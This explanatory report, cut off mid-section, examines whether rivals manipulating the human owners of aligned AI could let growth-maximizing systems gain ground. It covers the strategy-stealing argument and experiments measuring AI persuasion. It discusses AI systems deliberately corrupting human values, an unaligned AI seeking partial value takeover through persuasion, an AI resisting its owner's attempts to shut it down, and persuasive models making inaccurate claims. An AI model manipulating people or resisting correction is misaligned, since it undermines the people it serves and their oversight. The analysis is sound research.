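# Manipulating the human owners of AI: a weakness that growth-maximizing systems may lack

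## The claim and the argument it comes from

The owner, or principal, of an AI system is the person or group whose wishes the system serves, such as the user of an assistant, a company or a ministry. Researchers in AI alignment try to make such systems pursue what their owners actually want, and much of the worry about advanced AI is that they will fail and an unaligned system will pursue some goal of its own. The problem here arises when they succeed, because anyone who changes what the owner wants also changes what a faithful AI does, without touching the AI. An AI with one unchanging goal, such as its own growth, has no owner whose change of mind would affect it, so a rival seems to have no one to manipulate.

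If human owners of AI can be manipulated in ways that growth-maximizing systems cannot, people could lose ground to those systems even after solving alignment, and without losing any economic or military contest. This idea makes most sense as an objection to a fairly hopeful argument about who will control the long-run future.

### Why 99% might stay 99%

In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), alignment researcher Paul Christiano imagined a world where unaligned AI controls 1% of resources and humans control the other 99%. He hoped that at least 99% of the universe's resources would then end up, in expectation, going to things humans like. He based this hope on a theorem that Jessica Taylor proved in *Strategies for Coalitions in Unit-Sum Games*.

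Taylor's game has some number of players, each of whom picks an action. The rules then divide a fixed total, which she sets at one, among the players, and nobody gets less than zero. An unknown fact about the world may also affect the division. The game is symmetric, meaning that if two players trade actions, they trade shares. A coalition is a set of players who choose their actions together, possibly at random.

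Taylor showed that in such a game, a coalition with at least (k − 1)/k of the players, for any whole number k above 1, can secure an expected share of at least (k − 1)/k, whatever the unknown fact turns out to be. To see why, suppose that k = 100 and that 990 out of 1,000 players form a coalition against the other ten. The 990 split into 99 groups of ten, and each group draws its actions from the same distribution that the ten opponents use. The game now has 100 groups of ten that all behave alike, and the same rules apply to each, so each group expects 1/100 of the total. The opponents therefore expect 1%, and the coalition expects the other 99%.

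The 99 groups never have to coordinate with one another. This mattered to Taylor because a small coalition can probably spy on a large one more easily than the reverse, and she did not want the result to depend on 990 players keeping a secret. The coalition does have to know what its opponents are doing and be able to do the same. Taylor was unsure how far that holds outside the game. The right way to gather resources depends on one's position, so a copier needs the opponent's method for turning a position into a plan, and she left open how anyone would infer that method from the opponent's behavior.

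The guarantee also gets weaker as the majority gets narrower. One reply to Taylor's post pointed out that nobody can improve her bound in general, and a five-player game shows why. Each player starts with a dollar and picks red or blue, and then the smaller color group splits the larger group's dollars. If two players team up and pick different colors, the other three can do no better than split two and one, which leaves them with $2.50 of the $5. So three-fifths of the players cannot count on more than half of the money. This limit doesn't matter much when the majority is 99 to 1, but it might at 60 to 40.

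To apply outside the game, the argument needs what Christiano named the strategy-stealing assumption. This assumption holds that whatever an unaligned AI might do to influence the distant future, a similarly sized group of humans can do something comparable and gain roughly as much flexible influence. Flexible influence means resources and power whose final use people can decide later. Christiano wanted that flexibility because humans don't yet know what they want in the long run.

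The assumption looks reasonable for simply accumulating resources. If an unaligned AI gets rich by some method, an aligned AI can use the same method and put the money into a different bank account. A majority can also copy a strategy of favoring people who share one's values, although a minority can't copy it back. Christiano was less sure about maneuvers that don't involve gathering resources, such as using a parliament's obscure rules to favor one set of values. He admitted that he had no clean argument for the assumption. He concluded that it "isn't really true" but is close enough that one can act as if it were, and then study how it fails.

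People still rely on the strategy-stealing assumption, which holds that humans can keep pace with AIs roughly as a saver keeps pace with the market by holding an index fund. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) examined how incremental progress in AI could erode human influence over the economy, culture and the state without an abrupt takeover. *Gradual Disempowerment: Concrete Research Projects* (2025), a later piece by one of the co-authors, collects the most prominent counterarguments and lists the strategy-stealing assumption first.

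### Two failures that run through persuasion

Taylor's theorem counts shares and the players who hold them, so it doesn't account for a move that leaves every share in place and changes only what the holder will do with it. Flexible influence is open to this kind of move because someone else can still sway an owner who will decide later. The index-fund picture has the same gap, since a saver can match the market exactly and then give the money to a fraudster. The follow-up to Kulveit and colleagues contains a relevant remark, made in another context, that the systems around people largely shape what they want and that people do sometimes vote for destructive changes in values.

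Christiano listed eleven ways in which the assumption could fail. He put unsolved alignment first and thought it the most important. Some of the others don't involve psychology. For example, a minority could threaten to destroy the world unless it gets an even split, a threat the majority could not usefully make. Two of the ways concern persuasion.

Christiano began the argument he called "persuasion as fragility" with physical danger. An AI that serves humans will probably try to keep them alive, while an AI that cares only about paperclips can threaten them with a plague. Christiano saw a more general difficulty, which is that "do what this human wants" is a simple description of a goal only while one has access to the human. An agent with that goal has a weakness that other agents don't. If an AI defines its values as whatever Paul wants, a rival can exploit this weakness without physically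 harming Paul, by changing what he wants.

A goal of this kind is an owner-referenced goal, whose content is whatever the owner wants, so it changes when the owner changes. A fixed goal does not refer to what any living person currently wants. An owner-referenced goal makes the owner part of the system's attack surface, the set of points where an adversary can act on a system to change what it does. Christiano had in mind an attack by manipulation, which here means influence that bypasses a person's judgment. People dispute where manipulation ends and legitimate persuasion begins, and that dispute will complicate every defense.

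Christiano thought that if humans turn out to be very easy to manipulate, and they keep talking to each other and dealing with the world anyway, the extra attack surface "could become a huge liability". He considered manipulation easier to defend against than physical attack, because people can stop talking except in tightly controlled settings. But they may refuse to, since he reckoned that most people would accept a wall between themselves and something frightening but would find losing contact with other humans much harder to accept. He therefore allowed that the problem might be worse than physical fragility.

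Christiano calls the other failure "asymmetric persuasion." People may be easier to convince of some values than of others. In his example, people adopt a simple ideology, such as maximizing the complexity of the universe, more readily than any subtle one. Those who hold the easier values can then use persuasion as a strategy that those with harder values can't copy, because harder values gain fewer converts for the same effort.

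Persuasion as fragility and asymmetric persuasion are easy to confuse. Persuasion as fragility depends on how an AI gets its goal. The content of the message hardly matters, since a rival can gain by making an owner greedy, frightened, or merely passive. Two human coalitions with similar AI systems can use it against each other, so some symmetry remains between them. That symmetry breaks when one side has no owner to manipulate. Asymmetric persuasion depends on the content of the values, and it can favor one group of humans over another even if no AI is involved.

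Christiano ranked asymmetric persuasion as ultimately more important than fragility because it matters before powerful AI exists. He had mixed feelings about it, though. He plainly endorsed some kinds of argument and deliberation, and to the extent that his own views came from deliberation he would not endorse, he felt some sympathy for future people shaped by increasingly sophisticated arguments. That sympathy did not extend to cases where a machine searches by brute force for whatever argument will make someone want to maximize complexity. If people decided to maximize complexity on that basis, he would not conclude that it was probably fine. He gave no probability for either failure.

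In the comments, he described a related case that he thought probably belonged in the post. He was particularly concerned about people who hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time. They could do this out of enthusiasm, without anyone tricking them.

### Wei Dai's two problems

Christiano credited the idea of asymmetric persuasion to Wei Dai, a writer on AI safety who later argued with him at length in the comments on the post. Wei Dai had earlier described two problems that he thought alignment researchers were neglecting, only one of which requires an adversary.

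The first problem is that helpful, well-meaning AI could corrupt human values by accident. Machine-learning systems behave badly on inputs far from those they were trained on, and on inputs designed to fool them. Wei Dai saw no reason to expect human values to be more robust. An AI might give people so much power so quickly that their moral development can't keep up. It might also offer them options that some part of their motivation can't resist, like video games and social media but stronger. An AI asked to find out what its owner most wants could in effect search for inputs on which the owner's judgment fails. While sincerely trying to help, it could produce a moral argument that is extremely convincing but wrong.

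The other problem is deliberate corruption of people's values. In a world of many AIs that answer to different owners, or to none, each party has a strong incentive to use its AIs to shift other people's values in its own favor, even when the victims lose more than it gains. Wei Dai thought the attacker had the easier job, because success at changing a mind is easier to measure, and so to train for, than success at protecting one. Cutting off all outside contact would work as a defense, but it would also stunt the moral growth of whoever did it.

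Wei Dai saw a further advantage for AIs with simple utility functions, which are rules that score outcomes by how much the agent wants them. He thought such AIs would be better at both manipulating others' values and protecting their own than AIs whose owners have complicated values and are unsure about them. He included both unaligned AIs and AIs aligned to people who *think* their values are simple. A fanatic with an obedient AI would therefore have an advantage over a thoughtful person with an equally obedient AI.

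In a comment on Christiano's post, Wei Dai turned this into a general objection. Human owners make mistakes about their own goals. An AI that respects those mistakes, because its designers want it to stay open to correction, will do worse than one that disregards them, and worse still when unaligned AIs can exploit human error. Christiano answered that he meant an AI that serves preferences-on-reflection, which are roughly what a person would want after careful, well-informed thought, rather than what the person says now. On that reading, talking an owner into something foolish needn't redirect the AI. But somebody still has to work out what the owner would conclude after careful thought. Another commenter, riceissa, noted that owners will probably be unhappy with an AI that acts on those conclusions, since the point of reflecting is to change one's views. Christiano allowed that any particular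 process of reflection might fail to capture what a person actually wants.

### A rival with nobody to persuade

Neither writer said much about what the favored rival would be like, but the philosopher Joe Carlsmith did in a July 2025 talk, *Can goodness compete?* He distinguished between the labor that gets things done, the values that direct the labor, and the things valued. When parents hire a guard for their children, the guard supplies the labor, the parents supply the values, and the children are what the values are about. Carlsmith expects biological human labor to become wildly uncompetitive once AI is advanced enough, but human values could still compete if AIs did the work on their behalf. He described a scenario, which he called weird, where everyone has an AI assistant that makes money, fights off threats, and comes back to ask what to do with the proceeds.

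A rival that uses persuasion can exploit the assistant's need to return to a person for instructions. The assistant may be unbeatable at its work, but the quality of that work doesn't protect the person from manipulation.

Carlsmith then asked whether holding some values is itself a competitive disadvantage, even if alignment is solved. His hardest case was "locust-like" values, which aim only at growing and consuming resources as fast as possible. A paperclip maximizer seeks resources as a means to another goal, so it has a reason not to waste them, and others can bargain with it to avoid a ruinous race. A locust would burn a galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster, and because consuming resources is its goal, others have nothing to offer it in a bargain. Carlsmith came to regret the word "locust" as a slur on such beings and suggested "power maximizer". This report uses "growth maximizer"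 for any system, with or without a human owner, whose only final goal is to increase its own resources or reach.

Carlsmith mentioned persuasion only in passing, in a list of other ways the strategy-stealing assumption might fail. He listed persuasion asymmetries separately from "unique vulnerabilities" such as having to protect frail biological humans. He did not claim that growth maximizers are immune to influence. He also conceded that his method was a little unfair, because he got to pick the rival from all possible value systems, and he took some comfort that real competition may never produce that exact rival. When a questioner said that the first locusts would surely be half-locusts, he replied that there would still be pressure toward full locusts.

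The half-locusts matter more here than they did in his talk. A company's AI that pursues growth because the board wants growth has an owner-referenced goal, whatever its behavior looks like from outside, so a rival can redirect it by changing what the board wants. A paperclip maximizer, like a locust, could not be redirected this way. Any protection against losing a goal through one's owner comes from the goal being fixed, while pursuing growth makes the system put nearly everything it has into getting ahead.

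### Three statements to test

The claim that growth maximizers have an advantage over human owners combines three statements, any of which could be false even if the other two are true.

The claim requires, first, that rivals can influence owners. The influence has to be strong enough to change the instructions an owner gives, and it has to last until the AI has acted on them. A shift of opinion on a questionnaire may meet neither condition. The influence also has to withstand any help the owner gets from friends, institutions and the owner's own AI.

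The claim also requires that rivals cannot manipulate growth maximizers, or can do so only with much greater difficulty. The usual reason given is goal preservation, the tendency of a goal-directed agent to resist changes to its goal because a changed goal would serve the present one worse. But that prediction concerns idealized agents. Actual AI agents may show goal drift, a measured departure from the objective they were given, and a system that someone can argue out of its objective is open to manipulation whether or not it has an owner.

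Finally, the difference has to shift influence. Suppose a human-centered coalition, meaning people and institutions whose AI systems serve human values, holds 99% of the world's resources. A rival who wins over a few scattered owners has gained almost nothing, and a majority that notices in time can stop a minority without copying it. A slower route is harder to notice. *Partial value takeover without world takeover*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes an AI with unusual values that promotes them quite openly through writing, video and social media, because a modest effect on what humans want may be worth more to it than a small chance of seizing everything. In Taylor's accounting, the coalition would still hold its 99%, but some of those resources would now serve the AI's ends.

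## How changing an owner changes what the owner's AI does

A rival can get hold of a factory without tampering with the AI that runs it. Suppose the rival sends the factory's owner a forged market study predicting that the factory will soon be worthless. She believes the study and tells her AI to sell. The AI does as she asks. It finds a buyer, drafts the contract and transfers the factory to a firm that the rival controls.

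### From a message to a transfer

For this attack to work, the message has to change the owner's mind, she has to change her instructions, and the AI has to carry them out. The chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. If the message changes her mind one time in ten, she then changes her instructions half the time, and an unreliable AI completes the sale 60% of the time, the attack would succeed 3% of the time. If she had a more faithful AI that completed 99% of what she asked, the same message would succeed almost 5% of the time, so the rival would benefit from the improvement in her AI.

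Human staff can slow down a manipulated owner's instructions. An accountant may ask awkward questions and a lawyer may take three weeks, which gives the owner time to reconsider. A fast and obedient AI removes that delay. Alignment can also help a human rival carry out the manipulation, because the rival's own AI will do as it is told.

A message sometimes leads directly to a payment. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children.

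How well an attack works also depends on which of the owner's wishes the AI serves. In his exchange with Wei Dai, Christiano explained that he had in mind something closer to "make me money, and keep me in control of it" than to "Start a car company, I hear those are profitable". An AI with the broader instruction would check the market study before selling, because a bad sale wouldn't make its owner any money. A lie about how to make money may therefore fail, but the broader instruction doesn't protect her from a change in what she wants the money for.

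The AI could go further and refuse an instruction that its owner would reject after careful thought. Wei Dai worried that an AI built this way might also resist her attempts to switch it off. Christiano allowed that, for robustness, people may want an AI to always accept correction, even when, on reflection, they would prefer it didn't. This is a sensible precaution against a mistaken AI, but it also means the AI will accept "corrections" from an owner someone else has manipulated.

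### Five things a rival can change

The factory owner sold her factory because she was deceived about the facts. This is ordinary fraud, and its damage is the easiest kind to reverse because her aims never changed. Once she learns the truth, she will want the factory back, and the AI that arranged the sale will work just as hard to undo it. She may not succeed, but whatever she still owns will again be used for her aims.

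A change in final values, meaning what someone wants for its own sake, is much worse. Suppose a rival convinces a retired engineer that the universe should contain as much complexity as possible, and the engineer puts his savings into that cause. Every fact in the rival's messages may be true. If a friend shows him that a machine tried millions of arguments to find one that would work on him, he can believe the friend and still think the argument is right. An owner who learns he was deceived wants his money back, but the engineer will use his AI to stop anyone from taking it back. He might still reconsider if he dislikes how he came to his new view, but the view itself gives him no reason to.

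A rival can also change an owner's habits without changing her beliefs or values. If she gets her news, advice and company from one assistant and approves whatever it recommends because she always has, whoever controls the assistant can steer her spending. Learning this doesn't break the habit at once, just as smokers who know the risks go on smoking. She has to find other advisers and get used to judging for herself again.

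An owner's choice of delegate or heir takes effect after a delay. If a rival's agent charms an elderly shipowner into naming the agent in his will, no ships change hands until the shipowner dies. Until then, he can easily change the will. After his death, the AI serves the heir, and the shipowner can no longer correct the mistake. An owner who irrevocably signs away control while alive can't correct it either. Christiano worries about a case of this kind, in which people hand their resources to an unaligned AI, so the delegate is the rival itself.

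Finally, a rival can attack an owner's loyalty to a coalition. Suppose ten cities agree to pool their AI systems against fraud, and a rival forges messages that convince one mayor that the other nine are cheating her, so she pulls out. Her city keeps all its money, but the shared defense is weaker. In Taylor's game, a player who leaves the coalition counts, in the worst case, as one more opponent. When the mayor learns the truth, she will want to rejoin, but the other cities will have to trust her again, and some may have made their own arrangements by then.

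### A foundation with $10 billion

This example uses invented figures to compare the sums at stake. Suppose a family foundation has an AI that manages its $10 billion endowment. The founder is 75 and can direct the AI without anyone else's approval. The foundation gives away $500 million a year, and investment returns keep the endowment at $10 billion. The rival is a growth maximizer that runs several companies and is trying to get as much of the foundation's money as it can within ten years.

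| What the rival changes | What the founder tells the AI | Money redirected in ten years | Once she learns the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| A factual belief | Give $100 million a year to a sham vaccine program | $200 million, if an audit exposes the sham after two years | She stops paying and tries to recover the money |
| Her final values | Put everything into growth for its own sake | $10 billion | She may not want anything back |
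| Her habits | Approve whatever the rival's advisory service recommends, which covers half of all grants | $2.5 billion | The losses continue until she finds another way to choose grants |
| Her choice of heir | Give sole control to the rival's candidate when she dies | Nothing until her death, then up to $10 billion | She can revoke the choice while she is alive |
| Her loyalty to a coalition | Withdraw a $1 billion pledge to a defense fund that several foundations share | Nothing to the rival, but the fund loses $1 billion | She can pledge again if the others will have her |

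The sham vaccine program would have to run for a hundred years to cause as large a loss as one change in the founder's values. A 2% chance of converting her is therefore worth as much to the rival, on average, as two years of fraud that is certain to succeed. A patient attacker thus has reason to put a great deal of effort into exploiting even a small vulnerability in her values.

The founder's legal powers matter at least as much as her psychology. Suppose that changing the foundation's purpose takes the votes of four out of five trustees, and that the rival has a 10% chance of persuading each one. If the trustees decide independently, its chance of persuading at least four is about 1 in 2,200. Real trustees talk to each other and read the same things, so the protection is weaker. The rival could also influence the choice of new trustees as old ones retire. This takes longer but doesn't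 require converting anyone.

### Why attack may be easier to train than defense

Wei Dai argues that attack has the advantage because trainers can score a persuader more easily than a protector. They can check whether people have started doing things that benefit the attacker. To score a protector, they would have to distinguish manipulation from useful information, and nobody has a reliable way to do that. If they scored it on keeping the founder's views stable, a protector that blocked every message likely to change her mind would get a perfect score, even though it would also block the auditor who wants to tell her about the vaccine program.

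Wei Dai noted that owners who see no need for further moral development can simply tell their AIs to keep out anything that might change their values.

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) used 56,283 conversations between people and OpenAI's GPT-4o to train a model to predict how much each reply would change a person's beliefs. At every turn, the persuading AI produced at least 12 possible replies, and this model picked the one it rated most persuasive. This increased the effect of a small open model from about 6 to about 9 percentage points on a 0 to 100 scale of agreement, making it at least as persuasive as one version of the much larger GPT-4o. Training models to imitate the most persuasive earlier conversations made no reliable difference.

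This is decent evidence for the half of Wei Dai's argument about attack, but the gains were uneven. Models that leading developers had already trained extensively improved by only about 0.6 percentage points. Hackenburg and colleagues suggested that these models' replies may have been too alike to give the second model much to choose from. They also found that methods that made AI more persuasive tended to make its claims less accurate, which matters for defense because people can check false claims.

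Davidson (2023), in *Let's use AI to harden human defenses against AI manipulation*, proposed scoring defense this way, using questions whose answers researchers already know. In a secure setting, researchers would train one AI to convince people of both true and false statements. Another AI would identify the tricks it used, and a detector would learn to recognize them. A technique is suspect if it works almost as well for falsehoods as for truths. Davidson didn't expect the method to work against superintelligent AI, partly because people might not be able to understand the tricks. It would also miss some manipulation by omission, such as never mentioning anything good about a group.

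Wei Dai asked whether Davidson's proposal would work for philosophy, where nobody has a list of statements known to be true or false. Another commenter, Lukas Finnveden, replied that ways of reasoning that do well on checkable questions might carry over to questions that can't be checked. Wei Dai agreed that this might help, but thought philosophical reasoning could partly be a different kind of thinking. His objection matters most for the largest loss in the foundation example, because the founder's AI can find out whether a vaccine program exists but has no known answers to check when judging whether she should value growth for its own sake.

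In another discussion, a skeptic of Wei Dai's view suggested that before an owner reads a letter, her AI might tell her that a different letter would have convinced her of the opposite, and ask whether she still wants to read this one. Wei Dai answered that bad counterarguments persuade people too, so the AI could attach this warning to almost anything, including a sound argument. Reading the counterarguments would also expose her to persuasion by her own AI. The skeptic still hoped that aligned AIs would defend their owners against equally capable attackers, but conceded that defense might be much harder than offense.

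### Human values and unusual inputs

Better training helps a persuader only if people have weaknesses for it to find. Wei Dai came to expect many by comparing people with machine-learning systems, which fail on adversarial examples, such as a picture with a few altered pixels that makes an image classifier mistake one animal for another. He came to think that people probably behave sensibly only in a small, hard-to-define range of possible situations, and often behave badly outside it. He had previously thought of human failings as something like software bugs, which show up in rare cases. If his later view is right, an attacker can lead the owner into unfamiliar situations instead of searching for a rare flaw, and a founder with $10 billion and an AI that can do almost anything may already be in such a situation.

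One researcher who replied to him thought the analogy was weaker than it seems. People can reason explicitly and have some sense of what they don't know, so they should be able to notice when a situation is strange. Explicit reasoning has also worked well in environments very unlike the one people evolved in, while image classifiers fail on pictures very close to the ones they were trained on.

Wei Dai agreed that intuition and explicit reasoning can check each other, and that people feel confused when the two disagree. But both can be wrong in the same direction, as often happens when people reason toward what they want to believe. He thought the check might work much of the time against human persuaders, though he suggested Nazism and cults as cases where it had failed. He doubted it would work against much stronger optimization. With enough time and friendly discussion, people might reason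 their way to correct judgments, but perhaps only a small fraction would.

Evolution may also have given people some protection against manipulation. RogerDearnaley, commenting on Davidson's proposal, argued that humans have long been in an arms race to deceive one another and to resist deception, so any trick that works spectacularly well on people would probably take superhuman ability. This offers some comfort about present persuaders but little about the advanced AI that worries Wei Dai.

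Christiano accepted that some inputs lead people to behave in ways they would not endorse on reflection, but he asked what else the analogy contributed. The details of the problem and the available solutions seemed to him quite different from those in machine-learning security. For example, developers can retrain a classifier on the images that fooled it, but they cannot do that to a founder. He described his remaining disagreement with Wei Dai as a mild, quantitative one about how important and tractable various problems are.

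A more basic objection is that no outside standard determines whether a person's values are mistaken, whereas a classifier is mistaken when it disagrees with the people who label its pictures. Wei Dai had no formal answer, but relied on the intuition that some values are more arbitrary than others. In his view, a value that someone holds because a cosmic ray once hit their brain is less plausibly what they really want.

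People who can recognize that their values have misfired may do so too late. The founder may well recognize her mistake, but not until a year after her AI has transferred the $10 billion. Another commenter overlooked this delay in arguing that people are immune if they can recognize the situations in which their values misfire, and that the problem has no solution if they can't.

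## How far conversation with AI moves people

The odds of converting the foundation's founder are guesses. Researchers have measured AI persuasion only where much less is at stake. They had AI argue with tens of thousands of people, mostly about politics, and recorded how much their answers changed.

### AI against champion debaters

Between October 2025 and May 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues ran the four experiments reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. They preregistered all four, filing their plans before collecting any data. The experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people from an online survey platform.

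In the first three experiments, each participant rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with one of ten UK policy positions. Software then matched the participant with a partner to chat with by text, either a person or a leading AI model such as Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4, without revealing which. The partner argued for the position, typically for about 14 minutes, and the participant then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about a neutral topic instead.

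The researchers sought out skilled human persuaders to compare with the AI. They held a four-round persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants and invited roughly the best tenth. They also hired professional canvassers, who had typically held about 10,000 persuasive conversations, and 56 debaters, four of them world champions, who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the issues everyone argued about, and the best persuaders in each expert group could win up to £1,000.

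| Human persuaders | Preparation | Shift they caused (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary survey workers | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 tournament winners | Three hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | Seven days' notice of the issues | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | Eight paid hours of research, plus practice | 8.3 | 4.6 |

AI moved people by about 13 points, compared with about 8 for the best debaters in the world. The researchers also looked for individuals who could beat AI. Among the 275 laypeople and debaters, they found no more apparent winners than chance would produce.

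### What a shift of 13 points means

A shift of 13 points is an average, not the share of people who changed sides, and very different patterns can produce it. Everyone might move from 40 to 53, or one person in eight might go from total opposition to total support while the rest don't move. The difference would matter a great deal to a rival trying to convert one owner.

Hackenburg and colleagues found that 48% of participants who started out against a position supported it after talking with AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking with various human persuaders. That is a large share for a 15-minute conversation, but someone who moves only from 45 to 55 counts as a convert. Some people near the middle would also have crossed it anyway, since few people give exactly the same rating twice.

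The neutral chat is an "active" control, meaning that the control group also does something. Subtracting that group's change removes whatever comes from answering a question twice or from spending time with a friendly chatbot. It can't remove politeness, because only people who have just read 14 minutes of argument for a policy can guess which answer would please the researchers. Hackenburg and colleagues replied that part of the effect lasted for months, which mere politeness would not. This is a fair answer for that part, but most of the effect did not last.

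### Thirty-seven claims in one conversation

To find out why AI won, the researchers first tried to teach the debaters to match it. Forty-three of them came back for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. They could talk to the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, see how far each of their conversations had moved the other person, and look up what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they made 54% more factual claims per conversation, but their persuasiveness rose by only 1.0 point, which could easily be chance. AI's lead shrank from 6.0 points to 4.1, measured within each experiment rather than across all three as in the table.

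Slowing the AI down worked much better. It normally wrote 294 words per reply in less than a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. A speed limit might therefore give owners some protection.

At full speed, AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the slower version made about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how far each group moved people. This falls short of proof that making more claims persuades people, because there were only 13 groups and they differed in other ways too. Hackenburg and colleagues could not tell why more claims would help. Each claim might add a little, a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that works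 on a particular person, or people may take a long list as a sign of a strong case. The last possibility would be the most worrying for an owner, because a rival could then impress her with quantity alone.

The earlier *Levers* study by Hackenburg and colleagues found a similar result with a much larger sample. Between December 2024 and May 2025, 76,977 UK adults talked with one of 19 AI models about one of 707 political issues. The researchers randomly gave each model one of eight strategies. Models told to offer facts and evidence moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Some techniques that political campaigners value did worse than the plain instruction, including moral reframing, which presents a policy in terms of the listener's own moral values.

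Personalization added only about 0.4 points. The models had at most a participant's initial rating, a written explanation of it, and nine facts such as age and party. A rival that had spent years reading one billionaire's correspondence would know far more, so this result is weak evidence of how well an attack on a single rich owner would work.

Model size mattered too, but less than how the developer trained the model. Ten times as much computing power in training predicted a gain of 1.6 points, while two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart. Together with the success of persuasion training on a small open model, this suggests that a rival doesn't need the largest model to be persuasive. With the best model, training and instructions combined, Hackenburg and colleagues estimated an average shift of 15.9 points, and 26.5 points among people who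 had initially disagreed.

### False claims that people don't notice

In the *Levers* study, an automated check rated 81% of 466,769 claims as accurate. Human fact-checkers helped the researchers validate the check. But when the newer version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, the share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. In the most persuasive combinations, about 30% of claims were inaccurate.

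The evidence suggests that the lies were not what persuaded people. When the researchers told one large model to use made-up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. David Rand, who co-wrote the study, told Science News, "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth" (*Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*). He suspects that a model pushed to produce more and more facts eventually runs out of true ones (Waldron, 2026, *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*).

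If that is right, fact-checking will catch a persuader that carelessly makes false claims but not one that selects only true ones. Without fact-checking, even the false claims may go unnoticed. In the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the share of a partner's claims that were false was almost unrelated to whether participants thought the partner had lied or made things up. Participants also felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones. An owner who relies on her own sense of when someone is lying would probably do no better than these participants.

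### Pennies and votes

A participant has nothing to lose by changing an answer on a scale, while an owner may lose a great deal by giving an instruction. The fourth experiment came closer to an instruction by letting each participant give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. It compared AI with 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. Conversations with AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence over a neutral chat, and conversations with canvassers raised it by about 7 pence. AI persuaded somewhat more people to give, but much of its advantage came from donors giving larger amounts.

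About four and a half months later, the researchers gave participants another £1 and the same choice. By then, neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much people gave, but the charity still had the money from the first round. Similarly, if an owner's AI carries out a sale within minutes, her change of mind only has to last until the sale is complete.

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, tested whether chatbots could shift people's choice of candidate, which people hold more firmly than a view on a single policy. They ran experiments before the 2024 presidential election in the United States and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. Each participant talked with a chatbot that supported one of the two leading candidates. In the United States, the chatbot for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters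 3.9 points toward her on a 100-point scale, as Waldron reports, while the chatbot for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points toward him. In Canada and Poland, chatbots moved opposing voters by about 10 points.

*AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) puts the effect of political advertising on vote choice at less than one percentage point. The American effects are therefore large for politics, even though they look small beside 13 points.

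The conversations also changed how people said they would vote. Americans who talked with the Harris chatbot were 3.1 percentage points more likely to say they would vote for her than those who talked with the Trump chatbot. That gap combines the effects of both chatbots, since neither group had a neutral conversation. The Harris chatbot gained her 2.1 points compared with participants' earlier answers. In Canada, the gap between the two groups was 8 to 10 points, depending on the candidate, and in Poland it was 6 to 9.

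Facts also mattered in the Canadian experiment. When Lin and colleagues had some of the chatbots argue without facts or evidence, the gain for the Conservative leader, Pierre Poilievre, fell from 7.2 percentage points to 2.5.

### Reaching people who aren't paid to listen

All of these participants had signed up for a study, and skeptics doubt that chatbots would have as much influence on people who hadn't. *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* argues that a message's effect on a population depends on how many people see it as well as how much it persuades each of them.

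*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) used simulations to estimate that persuading a voter costs roughly $48 to $74 with chatbots, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 with traditional campign methods. It still concluded that chatbots were probably not a substantial threat to democracy yet, because it is hard to get large numbers of people to talk to them. According to Hedrih (2026), in *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?*, the published version reached a similar conclusion, finding chatbots about as persuasive as traditional methods but harder to scale up.

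American campaigns have started trying to persuade voters through conversations with AI. Wisconsin Public Radio described an AI assistant that texted "undecided" voters before the state's 2026 Supreme Court election and offered to answer questions about one candidate, Chris Taylor. Taylor won, but her victory doesn't show whether the assistant helped.

In NPR's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*, Marty Santalucia, whose firm sells this kind of service, said that about 5% to 10% of people answer a text and that 10% to 20% of those go on to exchange ten or more. At those rates, 100,000 texts would produce 500 to 2,000 long conversations. Even if each conversation moved the voter by 13 points, the average shift among everyone who got a text would be 0.07 to 0.26 points. The real effect could be smaller still, since people who chat with a campaign may already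 support it. Santalucia also has a commercial interest in the service, and his figures measure how much people use it rather than how they vote.

A randomized experiment in Brazil may provide a better test. The University of Virginia's *Testing Digital Interventions to Strengthen Electoral Trust* (2026) describes the experiment, in which people who distrust the country's electoral institutions talk with AI on WhatsApp around the October 2026 elections. It aims to reduce conspiracy beliefs, nearly the reverse of what a hostile rival would want, but it could show how much of the effect remains outside a survey.

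Limited reach is a strong objection to the idea that chatbots will soon swing whole electorates, but a much weaker one to the idea that a rival could win over a single foundation by persuading its founder. The rival can spend a million dollars on reaching her, and if it succeeds, it doesn't matter how many other people would have ignored its texts. She may still be hard to reach if staff screen her calls and letters, but a rival who supplies the chatbot she already uses wouldn't have to get past them. Hackenburg and colleagues noted that suppliers could tilt contests by deciding which positions their models will argue for.

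### Holding their attention

Even people whom a chatbot reaches may not talk about politics with it for fourteen minutes if they aren't paid. Waldron reports that Rand himself called getting people to engage in the first place a high bar to clear.

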